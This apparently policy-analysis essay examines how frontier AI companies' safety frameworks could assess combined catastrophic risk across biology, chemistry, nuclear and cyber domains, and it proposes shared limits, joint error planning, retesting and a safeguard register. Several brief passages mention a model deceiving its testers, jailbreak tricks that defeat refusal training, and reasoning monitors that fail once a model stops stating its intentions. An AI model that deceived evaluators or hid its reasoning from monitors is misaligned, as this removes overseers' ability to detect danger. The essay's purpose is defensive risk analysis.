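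The most important result for joint risk is that every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. It is hard to combine the limits for the four domains into one when none of them has been defined.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, without judging how good the commitment was, and they acknowledge that companies may do more or less than their written commitments. An 18% score therefore doesn't show how dangerous a company's models are or how well the company deals with correlated risks.

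Anthropic, Google and Meta have all published new versions since that review, and the changes are mixed. Anthropic now promises an overall assessment but says it can't yet specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google still defines its critical levels by harm "at severe scale" and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Meta has become more specific about how it tests safeguards. It will accept a model's biological safeguards only if the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time when the tester uses common tricks to get around the safeguards. It describes similar tests for cyber misuse but sets no pass mark for them. Meta also widened its High rating to cover models that "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, not just those that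 uniquely enable one, but softened the consequence of that rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

Stelling and colleagues also warn that standards could slip for everyone because several companies judge their risk relative to competitors' models. Google, for instance, considers whether other public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards. If the leading companies' models all improve in general research ability at about the same time, each company could point to the others' models in every domain. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on such a comparison. It has also promised to disclose when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky.

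### The case for separate domains

There are good reasons to assess the domains separately. Someone who can tell whether a model's virology advice would work probably can't judge its advice on attacking a power grid, and some of the knowledge needed to assess nuclear risk is secret. Meta says that for certain catastrophic risks it will have to work with government officials, because they have the expertise.

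The domains also call for different countermeasures. Google wants strong protection against theft of models that can help with CBRN weapons because society has few good defenses against some of these weapons. It sees less need for the highest levels of security for models that can help with cyber operations, since defenders could use AI to adapt. A single score for both domains would hide this difference, which a safety team needs to know when deciding which countermeasures to build.

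Treating the domains separately makes it clear who has to act. If a model crosses the biology threshold, the biology team has a problem to solve by a certain date. But if the company's total risk is too high, each team can argue that another team should reduce its share.

The harms are also hard to measure in the same unit. Meta's list of catastrophic cyber outcomes includes both mass casualties and "significant financial loss," while its chemical and biological outcomes describe which kinds of people could get which kinds of weapons. To add them up, an assessor would have to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death, and how many deaths to expect from a weapon that nobody has used.

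A combined total can also give false precision. Righetti's interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with an AI coach ran from 0.15% to 13%. If the cyber team added an estimate of exactly 0.5%, the total would run from 0.65% to 13.5%, and a reader would learn hardly anything beyond the biology estimate. If the company published only the midpoint, the number would look far more reliable than it is.

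A combined score can even make a company less careful. If only the total counts, a low cyber risk could offset a high biological one, and the company might release a model without safeguards in its most dangerous domain. The existing rule prevents this because any one domain can trigger safeguards. These are strong reasons to keep the separate thresholds, but most of them don't apply to adding a second check across domains alongside those thresholds.

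### A limit on the total

Stelling and colleagues want every company to express its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. A company could do this for each domain separately, but the arithmetic for model B suggests that it should also set a limit for all four together. The review does not recommend a combined limit.

The limit could depend on how bad an event would be. Suppose a company decides that its models may add at most a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more, and at most a 0.01% chance of one that kills a million or more, whatever the domain. Its teams then make these estimates:

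| | A thousand deaths or more | A million deaths or more |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Chemistry | 0.1% | 0% |
| Nuclear | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Cyber | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Sum | 0.91% | 0.022% |
| Limit | 1% | 0.01% |

The company is just within the first limit but at more than twice the second, almost entirely because of biology, so it knows to work on biology first. It didn't need to estimate any correlations, because the sum is an upper bound on the chance of at least one such event. It also didn't have to convert everything to a single unit, but it left out purely economic damage, which would need its own limit.

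In the standard risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues follow, an organization decides how much risk is acceptable before analyzing the risks. This order matters because a company that had already built model B would be tempted to set its limit at 4% so that the model would pass.

The main difficulty is making the estimates. Most companies don't publish a probability for even one domain, and for nuclear technology there are almost no data to base one on. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend would make estimating easier, but a model close to the limit could then fall on either side of it. Teams would also have to negotiate over shares of the total risk, and the team with the most optimistic estimates would leave the largest share for the others. An outside reviewer could help by checking whether all four estimates are too optimistic.

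Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that lack a scientific answer from those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. Stating a tolerance looks closer to the second kind, since other industries already do it. Estimating how the domains depend on one another is still a scientific problem, but this limit doesn't require that estimate.

### Planning for an error in every domain

A company's staff could also ask what they would do if they had underestimated a model in every domain at once. Google warns that other people may work much harder to bring out a model's capabilities than Google does when testing them, which could lead it to underestimate the model in both biology and cyber operations. A model that deceived its testers could have the same effect.

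Suppose tests put a model 3 points below its biology threshold on Epoch AI's scale, 4 points below its chemistry threshold and 8 points below its cyber threshold. If the model is 5 points better than the tests show, it has crossed the biology and chemistry thresholds. If it is 10 points better, it has crossed all three. If each team plans only for error in its own tests, the teams would find that the company could handle any single crossing. In the joint exercise, they might find that the biology and chemistry plans rely on the same six people.

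The exercise takes some staff time but no new experiments or probability estimates. Its weakness is that the result depends on the size of the error the company assumes, since a small error will always be reassuring and a large enough one will put any model over every threshold. The company could base the figure on past mistakes, such as how much scores rose when somebody else tested the same model with better software. For nuclear technology, experts would have to guess how far away the threshold is.

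None of the four companies describes a test of exactly this kind, but they do leave margins for error. Meta tries to estimate the most a model can do in each domain before safeguards are applied, and Google sets its alert thresholds below its critical levels. These margins help if each is large enough, but they don't show whether the company could respond in three domains in the same week.

### Retesting after a surprise

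If a model does much better than expected in one domain, the company could retest it in all of them. This follows from the earlier analysis of shared testing errors, and Meta already does a version of it within cybersecurity. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model scores at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and doesn't release it before finishing harder, more realistic tests.

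The first stage is deliberately sensitive, so it flags even models that are still unreliable. A model that solves a challenge in only 13% of attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Later tests can clear models flagged at the first stage.

A company could extend this idea across domains. If cyber results far exceeded the forecast, the company would rate biology provisionally High until someone had repeated the biology tests with more computing power and better software. Automated tests should come first because the company can rerun them quickly. The laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks, so a similar trial makes sense only if the automated scores have changed.

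False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the company forecasts scores in biology, chemistry and cyber operations, and each has a 5% chance of coming in surprisingly high by luck. If these chances are independent, 14% of releases will trigger an unnecessary retest. A company with six releases a year would have nearly one false alarm a year. That seems acceptable if a retest takes days, but less so if it delays a release for months.

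A retest with the old software and budget could be worse than no retest, because it would repeat any error in the first test and make the company more confident in the result.

### A register of shared safeguards

A team that is responsible for one domain may not know which other teams depend on the same protections. A simple register could record this. It might look like the following, in part:

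| Safeguard | Domains that rely on it | What could weaken it in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | All four | A trick that works in any subject |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | All four | A model that stops writing down what it intends to do |
| Account checks | All four | False identities |
| Security for the weights | All four | A thief with inside access |
| Customer screening by DNA companies | Biology | Not applicable |

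The entry on monitoring reflects a dependence that OpenAI has acknowledged, which is that monitors work better when a model writes out its intention to cheat. Since July the company has expanded monitoring to most uses of its leading models, including all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. This makes problems in any domain more likely to be noticed, but it also means that one change in how models reason could weaken oversight in every domain. OpenAI uses several layers of protection to reduce its reliance on any single safeguard, and a register would help show whether those layers fail for different reasons.

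A register should also record the advantages of sharing. A model has one set of weights, so a company that improves their security because of one domain protects the others too. Google recommends the same level of security for dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities, and a much higher level for a model that could fully automate AI research at Google. If Google built such a model and followed this recommendation, the stronger security would also protect the model's biological knowledge from theft.

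The register would take little time to make but more to keep accurate, because safeguards change. OpenAI significantly restructured its internal research systems after the July break-in at Hugging Face, so a list from June would have been out of date by the autumn. The company would also have to keep the full register secret, because attackers could use it as a guide. Outside reviewers or a government agency could check it in private, and the public version might give only the number of domains that rely on each type of safeguard.

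The same labels would help after an incident. If the company records which safeguards were involved as well as the domain, it should find shared causes more easily than the NRC did.

### Publishing a joint estimate

Most ambitiously, companies could publish an estimate of their total risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the obvious place for one, since they already have to include an overall assessment and come out at least twice a year. A useful estimate would include a defined measure, a range and the company's assumptions about dependence between the domains. For example, Anthropic might write that its models add between 0.1% and 3% to the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe across the four domains, and that it reached the upper figure by adding the separate estimates.

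An estimate of the probability of several catastrophes would be less reliable, because it would depend on correlations that nobody has measured. The company could still describe the scenarios that worry it most, such as theft of the model's weights followed by attacks in two domains. Governments planning for emergencies might find these descriptions more useful than a very uncertain percentage.

Somebody in the company also has to be responsible for the total estimate. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and that only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Meta has since named its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who assign a model's risk rating. Without such a person, the domain teams would have little reason to question one another's assumptions.

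Publishing has legal risks. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it's unclear what would count as a violation. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer a vague promise to a specific limit. Anthropic has avoided some of this risk by putting its more ambitious plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the roadmap's goals aren't hard commitments. Regulators could encourage more openness by treating an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong differently from a broken promise.

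A published figure could also lead companies to compete to report the lowest total, even though a company that reports 2% may have safer models and more honest staff than one that reports 0.5%. The figures would be comparable only if the companies used the same measure, period and baseline, and their baselines already differ. According to METR, OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google uses a world without generative AI, while Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the comparison group use existing AI models. A company's joint estimate would be easier to compare with its own previous one, as long as the method stayed the same.
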